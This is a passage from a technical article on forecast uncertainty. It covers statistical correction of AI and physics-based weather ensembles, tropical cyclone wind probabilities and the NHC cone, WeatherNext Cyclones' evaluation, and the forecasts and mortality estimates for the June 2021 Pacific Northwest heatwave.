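In the middle row, the faulty ensemble's coverage on hot days falls 28 points short of 90%, and a perfect ensemble's would fall 15 points short. Selection therefore accounts for about half of the gap. It accounts for under a third when the weather is easy to forecast and about two thirds when it is hard. The example city, with a five-day spread of 3 °C in a climate that varies by 4 °C, is in the bottom row. Warming weakens the selection effect somewhat, because more than 5% of days now pass a threshold based on older decades. If 10% of days pass it, the perfect ensemble's coverage in the middle row rises from 75% to 80%.

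The gap that remained after correction therefore does not prove that the correction failed. Wessel and colleagues' test is more informative because it counts every day. Using the operational analysis as the truth, they found that hot extremes, up to and including records, occurred 0.94 to 0.96 times as often as the operational GenCast had forecast. That suggests little is wrong with GenCast's heat forecasts, but it is not evidence about AIFS-ENS, NeuralGCM or rain.

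### What past errors can't teach in a changing climate

Dangerous days are rare, so there are few to use for fitting a correction or checking a forecast. One remedy is to train EMOS with scores that give more weight to extremes, as *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) does for strong winds. This takes so much data that the method fits each set of coefficients to a cluster of similar weather stations.

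Conformal methods are limited by the number of past errors available. To give a range that misses only one time in 1,000, the classical method needs at least 999 past errors, and with fewer it returns an infinitely wide range (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025, *Extreme Conformal Prediction*). A year of twice-weekly forecasts supports a confidence of about 99% at most. Pasche, Lam and Engelke get finite ranges for river floods by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest past errors. This brings back an assumption about the shape of the tail, and according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the resulting coverage holds only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions.

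A longer archive contains more extremes, but its errors may come from an older model and a cooler climate. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) uses the whole archive, citing evidence that the benefit of more data often outweighs the effect of such changes. In Wang and colleagues' test on Pangu-Weather, EMOS had nearly the same overall scores when fit to 2018–2020 as when fit to the latest 60 days, although the two versions also differed in other ways. Neither result comes from a climate much warmer than the training years.

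Warming can bias an EMOS correction. At long lead times the fit usually gives a $b$ well below 1, because extreme forecasts tend to overshoot. The corrected mean is then a weighted average of the forecast and the mean of the training years' climate. If $b$ is 0.5 and the city has warmed by 1.5 °C since the training years, the corrected forecast is 0.75 °C too cold. With a standard deviation of 3.5 °C, the forecast would give a 1.3% chance of exceeding a heat threshold when the true chance is 2.3%. Forecasters can largely avoid this bias by subtracting the local warming from the archive before fitting the correction.

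Methods that learn from recent errors work well under slow warming, since the padding has years to adjust. Gibbs and Candès found the same with stock prices. In the 2008 crisis, a fixed method lost its coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility, while their adaptive one kept it. But the padding grows only after a miss. On the hottest day in the ten-day table, 39 °C, it was 0.7 °C, and it rose to 1.6 °C the day after. For five-day forecasts the delay is five days, and a short heatwave is over by then. Even five misses in a row would move Asch and colleagues' version only from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 94.5th. Moving back would then take 45 hits, so the ranges would stay too wide for weeks of ordinary weather. A larger step reacts faster but makes the ranges vary more from day to day.

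Corrections also break the links between places and between days, which a forecast of a long heatwave needs. Asch and colleagues correct each location, lead time, variable and probability level separately, which produces a set of ranges instead of ensemble members that can be counted. For EMOS, the reordering described earlier can restore the links, and *COBASE* (2025) describes a newer version of it. The conformal method would lose its guarantee if such a step were added.

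### When to correct and when to change the model

Correction works best on steady errors at thresholds that the weather often crosses. If a city passes its heat threshold 20 times a summer, a few summers supply enough cases to fit a correction and test it on a year left out of the fit. An ensemble with a cold bias or a spread that is always 20% too small can therefore still be useful.

A correction based only on the ensemble's mean and spread cannot add information that the mean and spread lack. Suppose an ensemble gives a 30% chance of dangerous heat on each of 100 days. On 50 of them the soil is dry and the heat arrives half the time, and on the other 50 the soil is wet and it arrives 10% of the time. The forecasts are calibrated, since 30 hot days follow, and EMOS would not change them. But a service that acts when the chance exceeds 40% would never act, although it should on the 50 dry-soil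 days. Wang and colleagues point out that ranking days by risk more accurately can require new predictors or a different model. In this example, adding soil moisture as a predictor would be enough.

The model also has to change when it leaves out a possible outcome, as ECMWF's ensemble did with Typhoon Khanun's turn towards Japan. Even for ordinary errors, a better model can improve a forecast more than a correction can. In Wessel and colleagues' test, uncorrected WeatherNext 2 improved on the CRPS of IFS-ENS by 25%, while EMOS improved on it by 14%.

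Forecasters who use the conformal method can track how much padding it adds to the forecast ranges. The padding normally rises and falls with the seasons, but if it grows from one summer to the next, the model probably no longer matches the current climate and needs retraining on recent years. Enough padding will restore the average coverage of even a poor model, but the ranges may then be so wide that the forecast for a dangerous day looks much like the forecast for an ordinary one.

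## Tropical cyclones: from storm tracks to local probabilities of damaging wind

A harbour may get damaging cyclone winds only once in ten years, so forecasters have almost no past errors to use in correcting its forecast. But they can study errors in the position, strength and size of storms over every ocean. They therefore forecast the storm first, then use that forecast to estimate the probability of damaging wind at the harbour.

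### Finding the storm in each member

Each ensemble member is a series of weather maps, and a program has to find the cyclones on them. Chalumeau and colleagues used TempestExtremes. It marks low points in sea-level pressure and keeps those that have higher pressure all around them and a warm core high above the centre, which ordinary lows lack. It then joins the low points on successive maps into a track. On their 12-hourly maps, a centre could move up to 12 degrees (about 1,300 km) between maps, and a track had to last at least 54 hours. A tighter limit on movement would cut off fast storms, and a looser one could join two different storms.

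For 53 storms from 2025, the program found the observed storm in an average of 66% of IFS-ENS members, 78% of operational GenCast members and 79% of WeatherNext 2 members. The probability of damaging wind depends on how a forecaster treats the remaining members. Suppose 33 of 50 members contain the storm and 12 of those bring damaging wind to a harbour. The probability is 24% if the other 17 members count as no wind, and 36% if the forecaster leaves them out. The lower figure is right if the storm dies or never forms in those 17 members, but too low if the program missed it. The program does miss some storms, including 4% of those in ECMWF's own analyses.

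Each point on a track then needs a strength and a size. Forecasters give the strength as the highest sustained wind and the size as twelve wind radii, the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each of the four quadrants around the centre. If the 64-knot radius is 75 km in the north-east quadrant and 40 km in the south-west, a harbour 60 km north-east of the centre is counted as getting 64-knot winds, while one 60 km to the south-west is not. This is only approximate, because a radius is the farthest reach of that wind within its quadrant, so some places inside it get weaker winds. Hills and buildings also change the wind.

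"Sustained" wind also needs a definition. US agencies average the wind over one minute, while many others average it over ten, which gives a lower figure for the same storm. Alet and colleagues used the US figures for every ocean to avoid mixing the two. *TC-Next* (2026), a paper on a newer cyclone model, notes that the strongest wind on a model's grid differs from both averages, so part of a model's apparent intensity error can come from the definition.

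### The chance at one moment and over the whole forecast

Suppose that six of ten members bring 64-knot winds to a harbour, but at different times.

| Hours ahead | Members with 64-knot winds at the harbour | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 20% |
| 66 | 3 | 30% |
| 72 | 1 | 10% |
| At any time | 6 | 60% |

A captain who plans to enter the harbour at hour 66 needs the 30% chance of damaging wind at that hour, while a harbour master deciding whether to move the boats at all needs the 60% chance of damaging wind at some point in the forecast. Alet and colleagues call these the instantaneous and cumulative probabilities. At longer lead times the members differ more about when the storm will arrive, so a map of instantaneous probabilities five days ahead can show a low chance of damaging wind at a harbour that is almost certain to be hit.

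Calculating cumulative probabilities also requires estimating a storm's position between forecast times, because most models save it only every six hours. A storm moving at 20 knots covers about 220 km in that time. If its 64-knot winds reach 40 km from the centre, two successive maps show areas of wind 80 km wide with a gap of about 140 km between them, and a harbour in the gap would wrongly count as safe. Alet and colleagues fill such gaps by interpolating each member's storm between the saved positions.

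### What the cone shows and omits

The best-known depiction of uncertainty in a cyclone forecast is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) draws around its forecast track. Traditionally, the NHC places a circle at each forecast time, large enough to have contained two thirds of its track errors over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out.

The cone covers only the centre of the storm. It omits the storm's size and strength, as well as its rain and surge, and about one time in three the centre lies outside the circle. Suppose the three-day circle has a radius of 190 km, close to recent Atlantic values. If track errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the radius that contains two thirds of them is

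$$r=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 3}\approx 1.48\,\sigma$$

so $\sigma$ is 128 km. Take a harbour 250 km to the side of the forecast track, well outside the cone, and a storm whose 34-knot winds reach 200 km from its centre and whose 64-knot winds reach 50 km. The harbour has a 35% chance of 34-knot winds and a 5% chance of 64-knot winds. The harbour in the earlier example that acts above 2% should move its boats.

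The NHC's cone has the same width for every storm in a season because its circles come from average past errors, but an ensemble's spread varies from day to day. The table compares a day with settled steering winds, an average day and a day with very uncertain steering.

| Standard deviation of track error on the day | Chance that the centre is inside the 190 km circle | Radius that would contain two thirds of outcomes | Chance of 64-knot winds at the harbour |
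|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km | 97% | 104 km | 0.2% |
| 128 km (past average) | 67% | 190 km | 5% |
| 200 km | 36% | 296 km | 9% |

The fixed cone is about the right width on average over a season, but it is too wide when a storm's track is unusually predictable and too narrow when it is unusually uncertain. A cone drawn from the current ensemble could be the right width in all these cases, but only if the ensemble's spread is calibrated. An overconfident ensemble would make its cone too narrow, while the fixed cone doesn't depend on the ensemble's spread because its width comes from the measured errors of past forecasts.

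The NHC's wind speed probabilities combine the two ideas. A program makes 1,000 variants of the official forecast by adding errors drawn from recent years, with larger track errors when the day's models disagree more. It counts how many variants bring winds of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots to each place over five days. For a decision at one harbour, the resulting probability is far more useful than the harbour's position relative to the cone.

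### Typhoon Bualoi and the problem of the mean track

A single forecast cone, whatever its width, suits a storm with one likely path. In forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS-ENS members split into several clusters at intermediate lead times. The mean track of such an ensemble can pass through an area that few members cross, as in the earlier headland example.

Most published track errors measure the distance from the mean track to the storm, so an ensemble gets no credit for having a cluster of members in the right place. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore put a small bell curve around each member's position, average the curves into a map of probability density, and score the density at the storm's actual position. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so lower is better. Suppose one ensemble has half its members near the true position and half 600 km away, and another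 has all its members midway between. Both means are 300 km from the storm. If each group has a standard deviation of 80 km in every direction, the first ensemble scores 11.3 and the second 17.6, because the first gave the true position over 500 times as much density.

The test used one 15-day forecast for each of 178 storms, of which 147 had enough tracked members to score. The last column of the table shows the average scores converted into a ratio of densities.

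| Storms | Model | Share of storms where it beat IFS-ENS | Typical density at the true position, relative to IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 1.2 times |
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 1.1 times |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast (operational) | 78% | 1.7 times |
| 41 from 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | about 90% | 2.5 times |

WeatherNext 2's lead is large, and it also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures better than IFS-ENS at nearly all lead times. But its lead comes from a single season. The score also ignores members in which the program found no storm, and the test includes only real storms, so a model that produced too many false cyclones wouldn't be penalized. AI ensembles don't always win such comparisons. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts one to five days ahead, NOAA's physics-based GEFS had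 a better track CRPS than the AI ensembles tested.

### Why intensity is harder than track

Broad air currents steer a cyclone, and global models simulate those well. Its strength depends on small, fast processes near the core that a coarse grid can't resolve. Intensity has therefore been harder to forecast than track. According to Alet and colleagues, the NHC's Atlantic intensity errors fell little between 1970 and 2010, while track forecasts improved steadily.

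The usual error is to make the storm too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times relative to ECMWF's analyses, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of them. Google had fine-tuned both models on those analyses, yet their storms still resembled the weaker ones in ERA5. In the 2021–2023 test, GenCast underestimated peak wind by more than FourCastNet 3 did, even though its CRPS around cyclones was better.

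The models got the link between wind and pressure nearly right. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the analyses. So the models seem to distinguish stronger storms from weaker ones and mainly get the scale wrong. This helps statistical correction, because a method that raises the winds without changing their order preserves the link.

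*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's AIFS-TC, a correction of this kind that leaves the global model AIFS unchanged and learns the errors in its intensity forecasts. One part applies decision trees to summary figures such as the storm's forecast track and strength, and the other applies a neural network to the wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The team trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on rapid strengthening, and tested it on storms from 2025. The average underestimate of wind speed fell from 29 knots to 2 knots, and the typical size of the error fell to about 11 knots, level with Google's cyclone model.

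The tested version of AIFS-TC corrects a single forecast, so it gives no probabilities. ECMWF plans to extend it to the ensemble, and that version will need a separate check. A correction that learns the best single value for each storm could leave the corrected ensemble members too close together, for the same reason that training on squared error pushes a model towards the mean.

### Rapid strengthening and Hurricane Melissa

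Rapid intensification, a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, requires several conditions at once, such as warm water, moist air and little wind shear. Often only a few ensemble members have them all. Suppose an ensemble's mean forecast is for a storm to gain 12 knots in a day, with a spread of 12 knots. Under a bell curve, the chance of gaining at least 30 knots is 6.7%, or about three members in 50, even though the mean gain is unremarkable. If the ensemble's spread were 20% too small, the forecast chance would fall to 3.0%. Real distributions often have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, as in the earlier intensity example, so the true chance may be higher than 6.7%.

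Forecasts of Hurricane Melissa in 2025 depended heavily on the choice of model. The uncorrected AIFS missed its rise to Category 5. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model helped the NHC predict both the rapid strengthening and the landfall in Jamaica early enough to give people time to prepare. The case shows that a forecast of extreme strengthening can be good enough for a national agency to act on, but this is the developer's account of one success, and one storm can't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

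### How WeatherNext Cyclones works

The Melissa forecast came from WeatherNext Cyclones, a model Google DeepMind described in *Nature*. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* page, the model ran as FNV3 during the 2025 season, and the NHC's adjusted version was called GDMI.

WeatherNext Cyclones uses the FGN method described earlier, but it learns from both the usual gridded weather data and IBTrACS, an international archive of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The developers turn each storm into maps. One has a smooth bump at the storm's position, and the others hold its wind, pressure and radii in a circle around the centre. The network learns to predict these maps along with the weather, so it forecasts where a storm is likely to be and how strong it would be there. A tracking program follows the bump and reads off the storm's properties at the centre.

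This design avoids much of the weak-wind problem. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind from WeatherNext 2's weather grid, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones also forecasts the observed wind directly. Alet and colleagues compared the two ways of getting intensity from the same network and found that the direct forecast was consistently better. The cyclone output is therefore a better source for a storm's strength than the wind map.

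Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model predicts intensity so well on a grid as coarse as 28 km. The most likely explanation is that a storm's surroundings and broad shape contain more information about its core than forecasters had assumed. A smaller version on a 111 km grid also beat most earlier models.

### What it gained in lead time

Alet and colleagues measure lead-time gains by choosing an error size and finding how much further ahead the new model can forecast before its error reaches that size. They compare the gain with a decade of progress in the physics-based models.

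| Forecast | Error level | Gain of the physics-based model over about a decade | Gain of WeatherNext Cyclones over that model, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track (IFS-ENS) | 300 km | 22 hours | 27 hours |
| Intensity (HWRF, a US hurricane model) | 15 knots | 31 hours | 40 hours |

The evaluation used a separate version of WeatherNext Cyclones for each test year, trained only on earlier data. It also gave IFS-ENS an advantage by assuming that its forecasts arrive six hours after the starting time, when forecasters usually wait twelve. For these reasons, the track result looks solid. The intensity result depends more on the choice of comparison model. HWRF is an older system, and its successor HAFS had a lower intensity error than WeatherNext Cyclones in a fair number of locations, though not on average.

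Wind probabilities matter more for decisions than average errors do. In reliability diagrams for 3 to 10 days ahead, the model's track probabilities were closer to observed frequencies than those of GenCast and IFS-ENS, and its wind probabilities were closer than those of IFS-ENS. The model also had higher relative economic value than IFS-ENS at many lead times and cost-loss ratios.

These tests have two limitations for judging the risk at a single harbour. The diagrams group probabilities into bins 10 percentage points wide, so all forecasts below 10% appear as one point. A model that gave 2% when it should have given 5% would be hard to spot, and many harbours and hospitals act on probabilities in that range. The "observed" winds are also areas drawn from the wind radii in IBTrACS, not measurements. A reliable 30% forecast therefore means a 30% chance of being inside the storm's recorded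 wind area, and damaging wind should be less frequent at a sheltered harbour.

### From 50 members to 1,000

The system went from 50 members per forecast in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. Suppose a barrier operator should act when the chance of 64-knot winds is above 0.5%, and the model's true probability is 1%. With 50 members, the operator acts if even one member forecasts such winds, since one member is 2% of the ensemble, but this happens only about 40% of the time. With 1,000 members, the operator acts if more than five forecast them, which happens about 93% of the time. Users who act only at 20% or more gain much less, and extra members can't correct an error in the model's spread.

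### What the referees objected to

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee worried that the training score judges each place and variable separately, so members could be well calibrated at every point and still fail to look like real storms. In reply, the authors ran an ordinary tracking program on the model's weather maps. Its track errors were close to those of the model's own tracker, which would be unlikely unless each member contained a coherent storm with low pressure and a warm core.

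The same referee asked why the model should learn weather and cyclones together, since its storm predictions never feed back into the weather forecast. The authors argued that a few thousand storms are too few to learn from alone, and that the network can reuse patterns it learns from the weather data. The tests they added support this more for intensity than for track. Training on the cyclone archive improved the track forecasts only slightly, and only from about day 5 to day 7.

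A third objection concerned the starting state. IFS-ENS perturbs it, but WeatherNext Cyclones starts every member from the same analysis. The authors agreed and corrected their text. The difference affects spread because the network can learn from past forecasts how much errors in the starting state usually matter, but it receives no information about whether today's storm is unusually poorly observed.

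The referee also thought it unfair to compare an ensemble mean with a single HAFS run, because averaging cancels errors. The authors replied that forecasters use ensemble means in practice and that the NHC's verification makes the same comparison. That makes the comparison reasonable for forecasters choosing guidance, but it doesn't show that the AI model simulates storms better. *TC-Next* avoids the issue by scoring each member of WeatherNext Cyclones separately.

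Another referee pointed out that the main comparisons include only storms that every model predicted, which favours a cautious model that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well. The tests of track and wind probabilities include every forecast, so they avoid this problem and are better evidence than the lead-time gains, which get more attention. This referee had also tested the live forecasts independently, and found that they predicted the probabilities of intensity and rapid strengthening better than existing models did.

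### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

WeatherNext Cyclones began issuing public forecasts on 12 June 2025. On 25 September its developers replaced the tracking program, which had been blurring the wind radii, so the live record for that year mixes two versions. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's next model, describes WeatherNext Cyclones as the best operational cyclone model of the season, citing the NHC's verification report. Alet and colleagues limited their own 2025 evaluation to the Atlantic and East Pacific because the records for other oceans were still provisional.

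Less evidence is available for 2026. The Atlantic season ended on 30 November, and agencies take months to revise the observed tracks and winds needed to score the forecasts properly. ECMWF has published one example of its intensity correction. On 20 July, the corrected forecasts for Hurricane Fausto in the East Pacific closely followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak. Maier-Gerber and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method, so it provides little evidence of how often the correction works. The 1,000-member ensemble is the change most worth evaluating, but its benefit should appear in small probabilities, and one season has few storms for testing those.

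### When a narrower ensemble is better and when it is overconfident

New cyclone models often have both a lower track error and a smaller ensemble spread. The spread should shrink as forecasts become more accurate, but it can shrink by more than the error. In the table, the error and spread are standard deviations to either side of the mean track, and 64-knot winds reach 50 km from the centre.

| Ensemble | Track error | Spread | Chance of 64-knot winds on the mean track | Chance 200 km to the side |
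|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 133 km | 133 km | 29% | 10% |
| New, calibrated | 100 km | 100 km | 38% | 6% |
| New, overconfident | 100 km | 67 km | 54% | 1.2% |

Both new ensembles have the same error, so they would look equally good in a comparison of mean tracks. But the harbour 200 km to the side of the track, which moves its boats when the probability of damaging wind exceeds 2%, would wrongly leave them in place if it used the overconfident ensemble.

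Trimming an ensemble let Wang and colleagues reduce the error of its mean track by 8–16%. If the members' positions follow a bell curve in every direction, dropping the outermost fifth reduces the spread by about 23%, more than the error fell. The trimmed ensemble therefore has a better mean track but worse probabilities, unless the full ensemble was too wide to begin with. Wang and colleagues also caution that members can share the biases of one model, so a small spread doesn't guarantee a small error.

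Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model for Tropical Cyclone*, compared the Chinese AI ensemble FuXi-ENS with ECMWF's on all 90 cyclones of 2018. FuXi-ENS had smaller track errors and a much smaller spread, which they present as a strength. But in most of its five-day forecasts the error was larger than the spread. In a perfect ensemble with bell-curve errors, that would happen in only 37–46% of forecasts, depending on the measure of spread. FuXi-ENS was therefore probably a real improvement, but somewhat overconfident. In ECMWF's ensemble the spread was usually larger than the error, as it would be in either a perfect ensemble or one with too much spread.

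Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar contrast for winds around the 2025 storms. In rank histograms at intermediate lead times, the wind in ECMWF's analyses fell outside the ensemble ranges of WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast too often, mostly above them. The IFS-ENS ensemble was too wide. Since the AI models' winds were also too weak, part of their mismatch is bias, and widening their ensembles alone wouldn't fix it.

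Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3 forecasts cyclone track and intensity slightly but consistently better than WeatherNext 2, though it is also more overconfident, with a greater shortage of spread in intensity and storm size. They suspect that the larger network overfitted the cyclone data, which, as described earlier, makes a network learn too small a spread.

To counter this, they switch off a random part of the network at each step. In training, the members that the score compares have the same part switched off, so the network can't learn to use this randomness as a source of spread. In a real forecast, each member has a different part switched off, which adds to the spread the network learned. The method helped preserve the spread overall, though evidently not enough for cyclone intensity.

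The shortage of spread was detectable because Rasp and colleagues trained a version only on data to the end of 2023 and tested it on the storms of 2024. The ensemble could have looked well calibrated on storms from the training years. To judge whether a narrower cyclone ensemble is an improvement, a forecaster should therefore check its spread and error on storms that formed after the period covered by its training data, separately for track, intensity and size.

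## Heatwaves: duration, early signals and the members that saw them coming

Heatwaves are often more than 1,000 km across, so a forecast that misplaces one by 200 km may still be right for most of the people inside it. The same error in a cyclone's track can determine whether a harbour is hit. Heatwaves also build over days, while a cyclone can strengthen overnight. Forecasters are usually more certain about whether a city will be hot than about when the heat will start, how high it will peak and how long it will last.

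### How a heatwave forms

Outside the tropics, most heatwaves begin when a ridge of high pressure stalls instead of moving with the westerly winds, a pattern called blocking. Air sinks under the ridge and warms as the pressure on it rises. The sinking air also clears the sky, so the sun heats the ground all day. Evaporation from moist soil holds the temperature down at first, but once the soil dries out, each night is warmer than the last, so each day starts warmer.

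White, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021*, traced 63 parcels of air back over the four days before they reached western Canada and the north-western United States. Sinking accounted for about 4 °C of their net warming. The other 14 °C came from condensation in clouds over the Pacific and Alaska, and from sunshine and mixing over land. Forecasting the heatwave's peak therefore depended on forecasting storms and clouds thousands of kilometres upstream.

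### What forecasters can see at 3, 7 and 14 days

Two weeks ahead, a forecast can at best show that a hot spell is more likely than usual over a broad region. ECMWF's forecasts of heatwave days in Europe are better than forecasts based on long-run frequency across the continent in the first week and in many regions in the second, but their skill fades in weeks three and four. About seven days ahead, the ensemble often shows the ridge of high pressure, but its members differ widely in peak temperature. At three days, the remaining uncertainty is mostly a few degrees in the peak temperature and when the heat will end. Most European weather services issue heat warnings two to five days ahead.

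Pyrina and Domeisen, in *Predictability of onset, duration, and intensity of hot temperature events*, checked ECMWF forecasts for six European regions, 7 to 21 days ahead, over 1998–2017. The model made hot spells too long and not hot enough in every region and at every lead time. Errors in onset and intensity were smaller at shorter lead times, but errors in duration were smaller at longer ones. Raising every member's temperature by the average cold bias would improve the peaks but make the hot spells even longer, so forecasters have to check peak and duration separately.

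### Why the daily maximum is not enough

The body sheds heat mainly by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Canada's heat index, Humidex, adds a term for humidity to the temperature $T$:

$$H=T+\tfrac{5}{9}(e-10)$$

where $e$ is the pressure of the water vapour in the air, in hPa. At 35 °C with a dew point of 14 °C, the Humidex is 38, which the Canadian scale calls "some discomfort". At the same temperature with a dew point of 24 °C it is 46, which the scale calls "dangerous". Two members that agree on a maximum of 35 °C can therefore disagree completely about the risk to health.

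Other indices also include wind and sunshine, and a forecast can be more accurate for such an index than for temperature. Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues (*Predicting the unprecedented*, 2022) evaluated ECMWF's forecasts of the 2021 heatwave. One to three days ahead, the high-resolution temperature forecast was 2–5 °C too low over large parts of the affected region. The forecast of the Universal Thermal Climate Index, which estimates how the whole environment affects the body, was mostly only 1–2 °C too low, and over smaller areas.

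Hot nights are dangerous because they give people no chance to recover, particularly in homes that stay warm after sunset, so *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of tests for forecasts of dangerous weather, scores the night-time low as well as the daytime high. In the 2021 case, *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) found that none of three leading AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based control forecast on the lowest temperature of the event, although all three beat it on days with ordinary temperatures. A good average temperature score is therefore weak evidence of skill on the nights of a record heatwave.

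Long heatwaves add to the strain and use up the reserves of hospitals and care homes. As described earlier, forecasters have to estimate the chance of three dangerous days and nights in a row by counting the ensemble members in which the whole run occurs. A chart of daily maximum temperatures with a spread band doesn't show night temperatures, humidity or how conditions on one day are related to those on the next.

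### June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest

Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C in late June 2021, breaking Canada's national record by 4.6 °C. The heat peaked around 29 June. The table shows successive forecasts of the heatwave, based on White and colleagues, Emerton and colleagues, and *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (Leach, Roberts and colleagues, 2024).

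| Forecast issued | Days before 29 June | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 59 | A 50–70% chance that June would be among the warmest fifth in the region |
| 14 June | 15 | Up to 70% of members with temperatures in the top 5% for late June somewhere in the region, and some beyond anything in the model's 1,200 past forecasts for the Lytton area |
| 18 June | 11 | Every member well above average at Lytton, and the observed regional peak just inside the range of a 251-member ensemble |
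| 21 June | 8 | High confidence in several days in the top 5%, with all-time records possible |
| 22 June | 7 | Many members close to the observed peak |
| 23 June | 6 | Every member above the highest value in the 1,200 past forecasts at Lytton |
| 25 June | 4 | All-time records near certain, but forecast highs often 1–3 °C too low |

The forecasts did not improve steadily. White and colleagues found that the forecast from 14 June gave a stronger signal than the one from 17 June, though it put the blocking high too far west. Around 21 June, many more members began to carry an atmospheric river, a plume of moist Pacific air, far enough inland. This helped feed the heat, and Leach and colleagues describe that date as a key change in predictability. Errors in position mattered even for such a large event. Emerton and colleagues found that five and seven days ahead, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast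 put the hottest area too far south-east, so it underestimated the heat in the north.

White and colleagues also report that meteorologists told the public on 18 June that a heatwave was likely the following weekend. On 21 June they warned of "extreme" heat, although forecasters usually avoid such warnings that far ahead for fear of raising a false alarm. By 23–25 June they were certain that all-time records would fall. They did not base the early warning on a single run, since single runs more often give false alarms of extremes a week ahead. Even so, Emerton and colleagues cite news interviews in which residents said they had seen the forecasts and found them hard to believe.

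### What the forecasts justified

Shapland, Lo and colleagues (2025) used the temperatures in Leach and colleagues' ensembles to calculate expected heat deaths in Vancouver in *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change*. They then counted the members with at least as many expected deaths as the observed temperatures implied. The actions in the last column are examples that follow from the cost-loss rule.

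| Lead time | Chance of heat at least as deadly | Actions the chance could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.2% (3 of 251 members) | Check hospital rosters, reserve buildings for cooling centres, update lists of people who live alone |
| 7 days | 37% (19 of 51 members) | Postpone staff leave, add ambulance crews, move portable air conditioners to care homes |
| 3 days | About 83% | Open cooling centres day and night, visit people at risk, cancel outdoor events |

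At 11 days, the chance of a disaster on this scale justified only measures that cost less than about one eighty-fourth of the loss they would prevent. But temperatures in every member were already well above average, so the usual preparations for hot weather were justified even without expecting a record. An official who waited to be certain of a record would have lost a week. Oertel (2023) points out that some protective measures may need more time than this event's short predictability allowed.

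The 11-day figure also depends on the ensemble's size. Leach and colleagues ran 251 members after the event, while ECMWF's operational ensemble had 51. If the model's true probability of such a heatwave was 1.2%, a 51-member ensemble would have no member showing one 54% of the time. Because researchers picked this heatwave for its severity, its member counts can't show whether ECMWF's heat probabilities are calibrated in general.

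The estimate of deaths was less accurate than the temperature forecast. It put heat deaths in the Vancouver health area at 16 over 26–30 June, whereas the coroner counted 117 in the township of Vancouver over a slightly longer period and 619 in the whole province. Shapland and colleagues caution that the boundaries may differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Their curve relating temperature to deaths came from summers up to 2015, when the hottest day in Vancouver averaged 27 °C, and they had to extend it to temperatures that had not occurred in the city. Health officials using that curve would have underestimated the toll even with a perfect temperature forecast.

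Shapland and colleagues also used ensembles that Leach and colleagues had rerun under different climates. In forecasts made 11 days ahead, one of the 251 members reached the observed level of heat deaths when the ocean and carbon dioxide were set to pre-industrial conditions. Three members did so in the present climate and 12 in a climate with about twice today's warming. The difference between one member and three is well within sampling noise. Leach and colleagues combined several lead times and estimated that human influence had made the heatwave about eight times as likely, with a range of 2 to 50.

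### The member that got it right

Leach and colleagues found that the member closest to the observed heat, in forecasts made 11 days ahead, contained the event's main ingredients, including the high pressure, the moist plume and the clear skies. That is good evidence that the physics-based model could produce the event through the right processes, but it doesn't show that this member's starting state was more accurate than those of the other 250 members.

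Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, tested that idea by giving the successful member's starting state to eight AI models, including GenCast, GraphCast, AIFS and Pangu-Weather. A more accurate starting state should have helped most of the models, but the quality of their forecasts varied widely. Results were also mixed with a starting state that Vonich and Hakim had tuned in hindsight, which according to Eos had cut GraphCast's ten-day error for this heatwave by about 94%. In 1,000-member NeuralGCM ensembles, many different starting states led to an accurate forecast. Miyawaki and colleagues suggest that the successful states may have worked because their errors cancelled the model's own.

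Forecasters therefore gain little from searching for the best member after the event, and they can't identify it beforehand. On 18 June the hottest members were useful because they showed that such heat was possible in the model, and roughly how likely it was.

Miyawaki and colleagues found that the eight AI models, run from ordinary starting states, forecast the heatwave accurately less than seven days ahead, about as well as ECMWF's model. This is encouraging, since their training data contained nothing as extreme there. However, *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) found that both the deep-learning models and ECMWF's single forecast had their largest errors at the peak. The errors clustered on particular days whatever the lead time, which suggests that the weather situation itself was hard to predict.

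*Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) points out that atmosphere-only AI models can't fully represent the feedback from drying soil because they have no land component. This may have mattered little in the 2021 heatwave, since Leach and colleagues cite evidence that dry soil was only a minor driver, but it could matter much more in a heatwave that follows a long drought.

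### The summer of 2023, run 7,424 times

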